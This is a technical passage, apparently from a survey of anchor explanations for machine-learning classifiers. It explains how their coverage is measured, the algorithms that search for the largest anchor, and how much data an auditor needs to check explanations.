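| 20 | 0.0000025% |

(The formula doesn't cover three features, where the fraction is $\pi/6$.)

Suppose we scale ten features to run from 0 to 1. The largest possible ball then has radius 0.5. An explanation that holds throughout this ball spans the full range of every feature, but if inputs are spread evenly, it covers only about one in 400 of them.

Volume can exaggerate differences just as badly. The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions is proportional to $r^n$, so with ten features, increasing the radius by 7% roughly doubles the volume. On a liver disorders dataset with six features, Izza and colleagues found a largest explanation with 98,379 times the volume of the ordinary inflated explanation for the same input. That is equivalent to being about 6.8 times as wide in each feature.

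A short rule's share of the input space doesn't shrink as features are added, because the rule leaves the added features free. A rule with two conditions fills the same fraction of the space whether there are two features or 100, while a box that covers 90% of the range of each of 100 features fills only 0.003%. A ball can't leave a feature free, which makes balls a poor choice for explaining classifiers with many features.

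Real inputs don't fill the space evenly. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, so an anchor for an image classifier could have a large volume without containing a single photograph. Probability coverage avoids this problem by measuring the share of inputs that fall within the anchor, as long as we know which distribution to use.

### Whose inputs should count?

An analyst can measure coverage by counting records in the training data, people the classifier will be used on, or artificial inputs made by altering the input being explained. Which anchor is largest can depend on this choice.

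The lender's 45-year-old applicant with an income of $70,000 has two perfect anchors without unnecessary conditions. When applicants are spread evenly, "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" covers 48% of them and "income at least $60,000" covers 40%. At a branch in a student town where 80% of applicants are under 30 and incomes vary as before, the first anchor covers only 12% and the second still covers 40%. Choosing the anchor with the higher coverage would give her a different explanation there only because the other applicants are younger.

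Precision also depends on the distribution. Mullins, who calls it fidelity, defines it with the same measure as coverage. The rule "income at least $40,000" has a precision of 0.93 among evenly spread applicants but 0.73 in the student town, where more of the applicants it covers are young people whom the lender refuses. A rule whose region contains only one label has perfect precision in any population, which is a good reason to prefer such rules when the population may change.

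If a reader wants to know how often an explanation applies, coverage should be measured over the people the classifier will be used on. Training data are a convenient substitute if they resemble those people. But a sparse sample may miss the model's true logic, according to *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), which studies small sets of features that determine a model's predictions across a whole distribution. The paper explains that some interactions between features appear only when the sample covers a substantial part of the input space.

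Ribeiro and colleagues formally define coverage under a "perturbation distribution", which generates artificial variations of the input, although in their experiments with tabular data they measure it on a separate set of real records. Yu and colleagues describe the variations as lying near the original input. A coverage of 0.5 could then mean that the rule applies to half of the inputs near the original, and those inputs may be a tiny part of the population. Seldon's manual describes coverage as a proportion of the population, but the number its text explainer returns is the fraction of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule.

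Coverage also depends on how the software generates variations. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take all the others from a single other record. Goerke and Lang, in a chapter on anchors for Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a common default that replaces each remaining value only with some probability. Mixing two records like this can produce a record of a retired 17-year-old, which then counts towards coverage.

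Goerke and Lang also show why an analyst might distort the distribution on purpose. In a cervical cancer dataset, nearly all the women are healthy, so most variations get the label "healthy" whatever the rule, and the method has trouble finding the features that matter. Goerke and Lang therefore keep all the women with cancer and only 20 healthy ones. This helps the search, but they warn that coverage then refers only to the altered data.

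If the full data contain 800 healthy women and 50 with cancer, a rule that picks out exactly the women with cancer covers 6% of the full data and 71% of the reduced data.

### When the inputs are collages

The problem is worse for text. *A Sea of Words* (2022) describes how the original software handles a sentence, which differs from the method in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper. The software keeps each word outside the anchor or replaces it with a fixed placeholder, with equal probability. The resulting sentences are often meaningless and can fool a classifier.

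If we measure coverage with the same coin flips, and no word appears twice in the text, each word survives in half the variations. A one-word anchor then has a coverage of 50%, a two-word anchor 25% and a three-word anchor 12.5%, whatever the words are. "Not" and "bad" would cover a quarter of the variations, though surely far fewer than a quarter of film reviews contain both. Coverage would depend only on the anchor's length, so looking for the shortest text anchor, as the software does, would be equivalent to maximising coverage.

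Ribeiro and colleagues divide images into patches called superpixels. An anchor is a set of these patches, and the software tests it by keeping them and pasting another picture over the rest. In their example, a neural network classifies an image as "beagle", and the anchor consists of parts of the dog. The test images include beagle faces underwater, in the sky and on human bodies, and the network still labels these "beagle" with more than 90% confidence.

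Ribeiro and colleagues admit that these images are "quite unrealistic". Practically no other photograph contains the same patches of pixels, so an anchor that covers half of these images doesn't apply to half of all photographs, or even half of all photographs of beagles. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against using such explanations to compare different images. Goerke and Lang go further and consider coverage undefined here, because there is no obvious way to match a patch in one picture with a patch in another.

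In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) tried to make the test images realistic. They used a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce new images like those in a dataset. They searched for generated images that matched the anchor's patches and used them to fill in the rest of the picture. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, using one image of each digit, divided into 15 patches. The average anchor shrank from 4.2 patches with pasted pictures to 1.63 with the fastest version of their method, and average precision rose from 0.982 to 0.993.

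The classifier was the same in both cases, so the shorter anchors came entirely from the change of distribution. David and colleagues suggest that when a patch contains a curve found only in a handwritten 2, the generator draws a complete 2 around it, which the classifier then recognises. They accept that this weakens the explanation, because the patches in the anchor may only be correlated with the ones the classifier uses. Their method was also slower, taking 1.62 minutes per explanation instead of about five seconds.

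Realistic inputs aren't always better. The underwater beagles are useless for estimating how often an explanation applies, but they show that the network can recognise a beagle without legs, which ordinary photographs might never reveal. An analyst could reasonably test an anchor on strange inputs and measure its coverage on ordinary ones.

### How global is a whole explanation method?

Coverage describes one explanation, but Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure for an entire method in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*. They consider methods that give each input either a list of feature weights or a set of selected features. A method is fully global if it gives every input the same explanation, and fully local if its explanations are spread evenly over all possible ones.

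They measure how far a method is from fully local with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Imagine each distribution as a heap of sand. The cost is the amount of sand times the distance it has to move. In its simplest version, the globalness of a method is

$$G(\mu) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\,[d(a,b)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the method's explanations over a dataset, $\pi$ is a way of pairing them with evenly spread explanations, and $d$ is the distance between two explanations. Hill and colleagues divide the result by the value for a fully global method, so scores run from 0 to 1.

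Suppose there are two features, and a method marks each as relevant or not. There are four possible explanations, and the distance between two of them is the number of marks that differ. If every input gets "only the first feature", spreading the explanations evenly over the four possibilities moves equal shares of them by 0, 1, 1 and 2, which averages 1. If half the inputs get "only the first feature" and half get "only the second", we have to move half of the explanations by 1, so the average distance, which is the method's globalness, is 0.5.

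Entropy, a more familiar measure of spread, does not depend on how different the explanations are. Hill and colleagues show this by taking the absolute values of a set of one-number explanations, which brings positive and negative ones together. Their score rises from 0.43 to 0.60, while the entropy stays at 2.09.

Hill and colleagues argue that each explanation from a more global method accounts for more of the data, which resembles higher coverage. But an anchor must pass a precision test before its coverage is considered, whereas a method can get a perfect globalness score by giving every input the same wrong explanation. They therefore recommend the more global method only when two methods are about equally faithful to the model.

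One of their experiments shows why this order matters. They made a dataset with two features and two clusters of points, where a different feature determines the label in each cluster. SAGE, which gives a single explanation for the whole dataset, had the maximum globalness but low accuracy at identifying the relevant feature. Integrated Gradients, which explains each input separately, was the most accurate, and its globalness was the closest to that of the correct explanations. On complex image datasets, though, the least global methods also did relatively badly, so more local explanations aren't reliably better either.

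Another way to get a global picture from local explanations is to measure the coverage of a small set of them. Ribeiro and colleagues choose anchors that together cover as many inputs as possible. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, a single anchor covered 4.8% of test inputs on average, but ten well-chosen ones together covered about half. *ExplainReduce* (2025) applies the same idea to local models, and counts an input as covered if at least one model in the set is accurate enough for it. On census data, these sets covered more of the training data than a single linear model for everyone. Unlike globalness, this measure does not increase when an explanation is repeated for inputs where it is wrong.

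## How is the largest anchor found in practice?

Once an analyst has chosen a shape and a measure of size, finding the largest anchor is a search problem, and the obvious search method can fail even with two features. Suppose a label region is an L made of two overlapping boxes, one 10 wide and 2 high and the other 3 wide and 6 high, both with their bottom-left corner at the origin. We want the largest box-shaped anchor for the point (1, 1), which lies in both boxes.

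A program could start with a tiny box around (1, 1) and push all four sides outwards at the same speed. The left and bottom sides soon reach the edge of the region, and the other two continue until the box is 3 wide and 3 high. The box can't get any wider without including points outside the L, so it then grows only upwards and stops at 3 by 6. This anchor has an area of 18 and is maximal, because no side can move any further out. But the maximum anchor is the 10 by 2 box, with an area of 20. To get there, the program would have to lower the top of its box from 6 to 2 before it could move the right side. That would reduce the area to 6, so a program that only accepts enlargements would stay at the 3 by 6 box.

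The loss is small here, but it can be arbitrarily large. If the horizontal arm of the L were 1,000 long, the same program would still stop at an area of 18, even though the maximum would be 2,000.

### Building a rule one condition at a time

Ribeiro and colleagues' program searches through possible rules. If each feature of the input supplies one possible condition, an input with 12 features has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible rules, and a review of 50 different words has about $10^{15}$, too many to check. The program also can't compute a rule's precision exactly, because it can only query the classifier. It therefore looks for the largest rule that reaches a precision of 0.95 with a probability of at least 95%.

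The simplest version of the method is greedy. It starts with the empty rule, tries adding each available condition, and keeps the new rule with the highest estimated precision. It repeats this until a rule passes the precision threshold. The result tends to be short, and short rules tend to have high coverage, but the method never compares coverage directly.

The greedy program can miss a larger anchor for the 45-year-old loan applicant who earns $70,000. Suppose it may use three conditions: "income at least $40,000" (precision 0.93), "income at least $60,000" (precision 1.00) and "age at least 30" (precision 0.60). It picks "income at least $60,000", which meets the precision threshold on its own, and stops with a coverage of 0.40. It never tries "income at least $40,000, age at least 30", which has a coverage of 0.48.

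Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps several rules in each round (ten in their experiments) and extends all of them. The search continues after finding an anchor, in case there is a larger one. Since adding a condition can't increase coverage, the program can discard any rule that covers no more than the best anchor so far. In the loan example, keeping two rules is enough. The program keeps "Income at least $40,000" in the first round, adds the age condition in the second, and returns the larger anchor.

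Yu and colleagues describe the algorithm slightly differently, with the search ending after the first round in which any rule passes the threshold. That version would return "income at least $60,000" no matter how many rules it kept.

Most of the computation goes into estimating precision. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine. The program plays it by generating an input that meets the rule and querying the classifier, and wins if the classifier gives that input the same label as the input being explained. The machine's payout rate is the rule's precision.

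An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which rule to sample next. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. This uses few queries on clearly bad rules. The version for beam search finds the best ten rules in a similar way. With a probability of at least 95%, the least precise rule it keeps is at most 0.1 less precise than the least precise of the true top ten. Before accepting a rule as an anchor, the program keeps sampling until the rule's whole confidence interval lies on one side of the precision threshold.

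The search always ends, because the rule that repeats every feature of the input is a valid anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate each explanation in their paper.

Beam search can still miss the largest anchor, because it chooses which rules to keep by precision, and some conditions are useful only in combination. Suppose a classifier checks whether two yes-or-no features have the same value and ignores 28 others, and all 30 are independent coin flips. If both relevant features are "yes" in the input, the rule that names both has precision 1 and coverage 0.25. But a condition on just one of them has precision 0.5, the same as a condition on an ignored feature. The first round therefore keeps ten of the 30 conditions at random, with a 44% chance that neither relevant one is among them. Later rounds can add both, but only to a rule that already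 has a useless condition, which the program can't remove. The resulting anchor has a coverage of at most 0.125, half the maximum.

*ReasonX* fits one decision tree to the classifier and reads rules off its branches, so it doesn't need a separate search for each input. In its comparison with Anchors, these rules were longer but had higher precision and coverage on average. The method was also ten to a hundred times faster. Requiring more confidence raised the coverage of its rules but lowered the coverage of Anchors. Because the rules are read from the tree, they can be wrong wherever the tree differs from the classifier.

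### Starting from an old rule

A few seconds or minutes per explanation is fine for a small model. With a large language model, each query is slow and may cost money, so the many queries behind one explanation can make it slow and expensive. When Yu and colleagues used Anchors to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, judged the sentiment of film reviews, each explanation took 513 seconds on average. Their method, MAnchors, took 59 seconds and used 87% fewer samples.

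The saving comes from storing rules. While searching for a rule with a precision of 0.95, Anchors passes through shorter rules with lower precision and higher coverage. MAnchors stores one with a precision of about 0.8, together with the input it came from. When a sufficiently similar input arrives, MAnchors first replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, if the stored rule classifies a review as positive because it contains "best", and the new review contains "nice" instead, MAnchors replaces "best" with "nice". It then continues the usual search, adding conditions until the rule is precise enough.

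The speedup was smaller for models that take less compute to run. MAnchors was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as Anchors on the other models in the main experiments, which included random forests and an image classifier. Yu and colleagues report that it also needs up to about 100 inputs per category to build up its memory.

Borrowing conditions speeds up the search without lowering precision, because the search still ends only when the rule passes the same threshold. But it tends to produce anchors with less coverage, because the borrowed conditions may suit the new input badly, and the program must then add more. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. Yu and colleagues describe the changes in coverage as modest in a further test with Gemma, a smaller language model, but coverage on one dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13, nearly a quarter.

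### Moving the edges of a box

When features are continuous, a program can also adjust the edges of a box directly. Sharma and colleagues do this with MAIRE, which maximises the share of data points inside a box subject to a minimum precision that the user sets. They use gradient methods, which repeatedly move every edge slightly in whichever direction improves the result. Moving an income limit by one dollar usually leaves the number of points in the box unchanged, so a plain count doesn't show which direction is better. MAIRE therefore needs its smooth approximations of coverage and precision, which change a little with every move. But a method that makes only small improvements can get stuck in the L-shaped region, just as the growing box did.

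Havasi and colleagues prove that there is no general way around this for a program that can only query the classifier. With $D$ features, any method that reliably comes within a fixed factor of the maximum box needs, in the worst case, a number of queries on the order of

$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor},$$

the number of ways to choose half of the features. This is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30.

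The theorem involves a reference case and that many alternatives, each of which allows a larger box in a different place. One query can distinguish at most one alternative from the reference. If the actual case is one of the alternatives, picked at random, a program must check about half of them on average before it finds the right one. The maximum may be much easier to find for real classifiers, but no method can guarantee finding it without assuming something about the classifier.

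Their own algorithm finds a large box without that guarantee. It starts from a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near one input, and searches for a box in which the two agree to within a set tolerance. If the surrogate always gives the label of the explained input, the box is an ordinary anchor.

On the L-shaped region, the algorithm would begin by varying one feature at a time from (1, 1). The horizontal feature can range from 0 to 10 and the vertical one from 0 to 6, so the largest box must lie inside a 10 by 6 rectangle. The algorithm samples points throughout this rectangle, checks which are in the region, and looks for the box around (1, 1) that contains the most points from the region and none from outside it. With enough samples, this is the 10 by 2 box. Because the algorithm compares whole boxes, it doesn't get stuck the way the growing box did.

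With more features, the algorithm splits them randomly into halves, solves each half the same way, and merges the results by adding one feature at a time. Sampling the whole space at once wouldn't work, because in many dimensions the gaps between samples are huge, so the largest box without a bad sample consists almost entirely of unsampled bad points.

The program tests each proposed box on fresh random points and rejects it if even one is bad. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of a box is good, it needs

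$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \right\rceil = 459$$

good points in a row, since a worse box would pass less than 1% of the time. The program tests many boxes, which gives it many chances to be lucky, so it makes each successive test stricter. After a failure it adds the bad points to its sample and searches again.

Havasi and colleagues compared this method with a greedy one that expands a small box step by step. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, their boxes had about $10^{15}$ times the volume by geometric mean, which corresponds to being about three times as wide in each feature. Their method took 245,000 queries, compared with 1.7 million for the greedy method. On the iris dataset, which has four features describing flowers, their boxes had about four times the volume. A test on artificial clusters of data with ten features gives a better idea of the practical difference.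 The new method's boxes contained 53% of the cluster around the explained input, compared with 14% for the greedy method and 0.5% for a region defined by distance from the input.

In another test, Havasi and colleagues could calculate the largest perfect box exactly. With 30 features, the algorithm found boxes with about 20 times that volume. Its boxes can be larger because they need not be perfect, and in practice about one point in 10,000 was bad. A box in many dimensions has so much of its volume near its corners that tolerating a few errors there allows a much larger box.

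The method assumes that the best box for a set of features lies inside the best box for any subset of them, a property called nestedness. This always holds with two features but can fail with three. Suppose the L has a depth of 10, but the part of its horizontal arm beyond a width of 3 exists only in a slice of depth 1, which contains the explained input. If the program combines width and height first, it chooses the 10 by 2 box and limits the height to 2. When it adds depth, the largest box within those limits is 3 by 2 by 10, with a volume of 60. The largest box overall is 3 by 6 by 10, with a volume of 180.

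### The largest cube around an input

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* makes the search much easier by looking only at cubes centred on the input. Its method, Ecertify, takes an existing explanation and finds the largest half-width $w$ for which

$$1 - |g(x) - e(x)| \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the cube},$$

where $g$ is the model's output and $e(x)$ is the output that the explanation predicts. The left side is called fidelity, and the main experiments require it to be at least 0.75. If the explanation predicts the same output everywhere, the task becomes the familiar one of certifying that a model's output stays stable around an input.

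Cubes with the same centre fit inside each other, so the program only has to find one number, the cube's size, and can't get stuck at the wrong maximal box. However, the largest cube can be much smaller than the maximum box. In the L-shaped region, the largest square centred on (1, 1) has an area of 4, while the maximum box has an area of 20.

The program doubles the half-width until a cube fails, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest half-width that passed and the smallest that failed. Suppose the true limit is 3.3 and the program starts at 1. It tries 1, 2, 4, 3, 3.5 and 3.25, and after ten attempts it has certified 3.297. In each new cube, it queries only points outside the largest cube that has passed, because it has already checked the inside.

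No finite number of queries can check every point in a shell, so Ecertify offers three ways of looking for violations:

- Uniform sampling picks points at random throughout the shell.
- Incremental sampling picks random centres and then samples around them. In each round it doubles the number of centres and halves the number of points around each.
- Adaptive sampling also starts with random centres, but drops the half where fidelity looks best and spends more queries around the rest, until it finds a violation or has only one centre left.

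If a share $p$ of the shell violates the threshold, $Q$ uniformly sampled queries all miss that share with a probability of at most $e^{-pQ}$. With 1,000 queries, this bound is about 0.00005 when 1% of the shell violates the threshold. But when only 0.01% does, the program will probably miss it and certify a cube that is too large. The other strategies concentrate queries near suspicious points to improve these odds.

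One experiment uses a problem for which the largest half-width is known. The explanation's error grows by 0.25 for each unit of change in each feature, and the threshold allows a total error of 0.25, so with $d$ features the largest half-width is $1/d$. With ten features, the correct half-width is 0.1, and adaptive sampling gave an average of 0.142 with ten queries per shell and 0.1 with 10,000. With 1,000 features and the same 10,000 queries, uniform sampling took 0.6 seconds, adaptive sampling took 5 seconds, and a general-purpose optimiser adapted to the task took 289 seconds. All three came close to the correct half-width. The paper recommends uniform sampling for up to about 100 features, incremental sampling for around 1,000 and adaptive sampling for around 10,000.

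A large region is useful partly because one explanation can serve everyone in it. LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default. On a credit dataset with 23 features, Ecertify could cover the applicants with explanations for about a tenth of them, and saved roughly 80% of the queries. Explanations computed separately for other applicants inside a region shared, on average, 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside the region.

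The savings depend on a loose definition of "inside", though. In the experiment, an applicant counted as covered if the top 60% of her features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the cube's limits, but the certificate applies only to applicants within the limits on every feature. Measured fidelity still stayed above 0.75 for most covered applicants, so the shortcut worked on this dataset, but it has no guarantee.

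In the same experiments, LIME had much wider regions than SHAP, another method that assigns weights to features. SHAP's explanations typically match the model exactly at the input but are less accurate nearby. LIME's are often less accurate at the input and more accurate further out. For one applicant, LIME's explanation fell short of the threshold even at her own data point and had no region, while SHAP's had one.

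### Exact answers for tree ensembles

All the methods so far treat the classifier as a black box. But if the classifier is made of decision trees, a program can read the trees and prove that an explanation holds for every input in a region. Each tree compares features with a limited number of thresholds, such as an income of $40,000. The trees treat any two incomes between the same neighbouring thresholds the same way, so the program can divide each feature into a finite number of intervals and work with those instead of individual values.

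In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start with an abductive explanation, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They then take the features in some order and widen each value into the largest range that preserves the guarantee.

One of their examples is a formula for a course grade. A student's score is the larger of two numbers, the mark $R$ for an optional project and a weighted average of the marks for a quiz, an exam and homework:

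$$S = \max(0.3\,Q + 0.6\,X + 0.1\,H,\ R).$$

A score of at least 7 but less than 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project has a score of 8. Her quiz and project marks alone guarantee the B, because the average would be 8.5 even with full marks for the exam and homework, and the project mark keeps the score from falling below 8.

To widen the range of the quiz mark, the program assumes the worst case, which is full marks elsewhere. The average then stays below 9 as long as the quiz mark is below 6.67. The program raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2, so it stops at 6.6. It can lower the quiz mark to 0 because the project alone secures a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The student learns much more from the inflated explanation, "quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and project mark from 7 to 8.8", than from "quiz mark 5 and project mark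 8".

This took 7.1 seconds on average across random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the label) for 38 datasets, with averages for individual datasets between 0.02 and 144 seconds. But the result is only maximal, so a larger box may exist. In the L-shaped example, let the feature space be the 10 by 6 rectangle around the region. For the point (1, 1), "width coordinate 1" is an abductive explanation, because every point directly above or below is also in the L. "Height coordinate 1" is another. Inflating the first gives the 3 by 6 box, and inflating the second gives the 10 by 2 box. The program selects one explanation before it widens anything, so it can return the smaller 3 by 6 box.

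The order of the features can also matter, since widening the range of one feature may leave less room to widen the next. Onestep, a method by Rocha Filho and colleagues, has the same limitation, as it handles the features one at a time and keeps the ranges it has already found fixed.

In 2025, Izza and colleagues showed how to find the largest anchor. Their program proposes the largest box that it hasn't yet ruled out, then uses a second program to search for a counterexample, which is an input inside the box with a different label. Each counterexample rules out every box that contains it. Since the proposed boxes never get larger, the first one without a counterexample is the largest anchor.

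Their disease-risk classifier, for example, labels patients as high-risk if they are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. The patient is 65 years old and weighs 85 kg.

| Proposed box | Share of the space | Possible counterexample | What the next box must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | Aged 30, 60 kg | Exclude ages under 60 or weights under 80 kg |
| Weight 80 to 150 kg | 70% | Aged 30, 100 kg | Exclude ages under 60 |
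| Age 60 to 80 | 33% | Aged 70, 60 kg | Exclude weights under 80 kg as well |
| Age 60 to 80, weight 80 to 150 kg | 23% | None | |

The program could exclude the first counterexample by restricting either weight or age. It restricts weight because that leaves 70% of the space, whereas restricting age would leave only a third. The second counterexample is heavy enough to be at high risk, so only an age limit can exclude it. An age limit of 60 also excludes the first counterexample, so the program drops the weight limit to get a larger box. The third counterexample is old enough to be at high risk but too light, so the program has to restore the weight limit.

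On the L-shaped region, the program needs only one counterexample to find the largest anchor. It first tries the whole 10 by 6 rectangle, which a point such as (5, 4) rules out. To exclude that point, the box must be at most 3 wide or at most 2 high. The largest boxes that fit these limits are 3 by 6, with an area of 18, and 10 by 2, with an area of 20. The program tries the 10 by 2 box and finds no counterexample.

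Computer scientists call this a hitting set problem. Each counterexample has a set of restrictions that would exclude it, and the box must include ("hit") at least one restriction from every set. Izza and colleagues translate the problem into MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy some logical conditions and maximise the total weight of others. Hitting every set is compulsory, and the weights are the logarithms of the ranges' sizes. They also tried an integer programming solver, with the same problem written as linear inequalities.

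The experiments tested the method on 12 datasets, with 25 inputs from each for the random forests. The table gives average results for five of the datasets, using the integer programming solver.

| Dataset | Features | Coverage, ordinary inflated explanation | Coverage, maximum | Seconds to find the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 9.65% | 9.85% | 0.6 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 11.84% | 24.11% | 21 |
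| Liver disorders | 6 | 0.39% | 4.20% | 13 |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 18.44% | 97 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.51% | 3.49% | 196 |

The ordinary explanations took less than a second. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends heavily on the classifier. For iris flowers, the ordinary explanation already had almost the maximum coverage, while for liver disorders the maximum was more than ten times higher. Explanations with higher coverage weren't generally more complicated. On the wine data, maximizing coverage reduced the average number of features in an explanation from 11.2 to 4.3.

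The integer programming solver finished all 300 inputs, but the MaxSAT solver ran out of time on 34 of them, even with the better of two encodings and a limit of 15 minutes per input.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Havasi and colleagues, which concerns programs that can only query a classifier one input at a time. A program that can read the trees can rule out counterexamples in a whole box at once. The number of proposals can still grow exponentially with the number of features and thresholds. None of the 12 datasets has more than 21 features, and the method as published applies only to tree ensembles.

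*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), the conference version of the paper, justifies this effort by arguing that a person should get only one explanation of a decision, and that the most general one applies most broadly and is therefore "the one most likely to seem sensible". The experiments measured only the size of the explanations and the time it took to find them, so they did not test this prediction about people.

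## What can a user learn or check from a larger anchor?

A larger anchor is easier to check because it covers more people. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it approves everyone aged 30 or over who earns at least $40,000. She can check this by asking other applicants, and a 50-year-old earning $45,000 whom the lender refused would prove it wrong. If the lender had mentioned only people aged 44 to 46 who earn $69,000 to $71,000, she would have to ask 1,250 applicants, on average, to find one who could confirm or contradict the claim. Whether she also learns more from the larger anchor depends on its precision and on what she already knows about the classifier.

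### Sufficiency and consistency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes how to run such checks without seeing inside the classifier, and separates two requirements. Consistency means that inputs with the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency means that every input an explanation applies to gets the label it explains, even if that input received a different explanation. For example, if a photograph is labeled "savannah" because it contains a zebra, every photograph with a zebra should get that label, including one whose explanation was a baobab tree. Both properties are matters of degree, and for an anchor, sufficiency at an input is its precision.

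One experiment explained the same census record with two anchors. The looser anchor applied to 7,438 test records, and the model gave 95% of them the same label it gave the explained record. The stricter anchor applied to 1,690 records, and 98% of them got that label. Both samples are large enough to make these percentages reliable. Consistency is harder to check because it counts only records that received exactly the same explanation, and only 53 received the stricter anchor.

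To estimate sufficiency for a whole method, the paper takes each person in a sample, finds the others to whom her explanation applies, and computes the share of them who have her label. If it applies to nobody else in the sample, she scores zero. The estimate is the average score. When the set of possible explanations is finite or countable, its expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)\,q(\pi)}\Big)^2,$$

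where $n$ is the sample size, $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive the explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the share it applies to, which for an anchor is its coverage. Suppose the sample has 100 people. If every anchor covers 10% of inputs, the sum in brackets is about 0.00005. If every anchor covers 0.1%, it is about 0.91, and the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. The anchors can all be different without harming this estimate, as long as each is wide.

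Narrow explanations can make a faithful method appear unfaithful. On film reviews, the researchers tested a method that explains each prediction by highlighting every word. Its true sufficiency is 1, but its estimated sufficiency was 0 because no explanation applied to a second review in the sample. A decision tree with 2,048 leaves, used to explain its own predictions, is also perfectly sufficient, but the estimate took 4,300 records to reach 0.9. A better estimator won't always help. The paper proves that two methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, even though one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5.

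### How much data does an audit need?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied the same problem for continuous features and for explainers nobody has reason to trust. They imagine a company that screens job applications with a classifier and wants its explanations to look fair. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their decision letters. The auditor sees only a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, and can't query the classifier.

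An explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the real classifier $f$ there. For an anchor, $g_x$ gives one label throughout the region. Two quantities describe the explanation:

$$\text{local loss} = P_{z\sim D}\big(g_x(z)\neq f(z) \mid z\in R_x\big), \qquad \text{local mass} = P_{z\sim D}(z\in R_x).$$

An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision, and its local mass is its coverage, measured as probability under the distribution of real inputs. A method's locality, $\lambda$, is the smallest local mass (strictly, the infimum) among its explanations for all inputs that can occur. Despite the name, a method with high locality gives broad explanations.

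The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for acceptable local loss, then estimates the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this share to an average loss, because the average can be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

Their main theorem is a lower bound on the data the auditor needs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two error tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share. For any auditing procedure, there is a classifier and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ such that the procedure gives an inaccurate answer with probability at least 1/3 if the sample size is

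$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. This already holds for explanations that are boxes with a single predicted label, which is the form anchors take. There is also an upper bound. A simple procedure succeeds with a sample of about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

people, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance for the share. The procedure sets aside some people whose explanations it will test, and uses everyone else to see how often each explanation fails. In both bounds, the data needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, so halving the coverage of the narrowest explanation about doubles the sample.

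Checking a single anchor shows where $1/\lambda$ comes from. To estimate a precision of about 0.95 to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, we need about 456 applicants inside the anchor. If the anchor covers 48% of applicants, a sample of 950 will contain about that many. If it covers 0.08%, we need a sample of 570,000.

An auditor cannot always avoid this by checking many anchors with only a few test people in each and combining the results, as the difficult part of the proof shows. Suppose half of a lender's anchors are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20% of the people inside, while a second lender's anchors are all wrong for 10%. An auditor who tolerates errors up to 15% should reject half of the first lender's anchors and none of the second's. But if the sample never contains more than one test person per anchor, about one test in ten will fail at either lender,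 however many anchors the auditor checks. With two people in the same anchor, the auditor can begin to tell the lenders apart, because both tests fail 2% of the time at the first and 1% at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct longer lists of error rates that remain indistinguishable until some anchor contains many test people.

The lower bound applies more narrowly than the paper's title suggests. The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is less than $\varepsilon_2^2$ and that $\varepsilon_2$ is below 1/48, so the result covers only methods whose narrowest explanation applies to less than about 0.04% of inputs. It is also a worst-case result, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tables with few features, but conclude that groups of users will never be able to verify explanations of classifiers with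 many features unless they have more access to the model.

An auditor who can create inputs inside an anchor and query the classifier does not have to wait for applicants who fall inside it. The 459 successful tests that Havasi and colleagues require are then enough for an anchor of any size. This check works only if the company answers the queries with the same classifier it uses on real applicants, which a dishonest company might not do.

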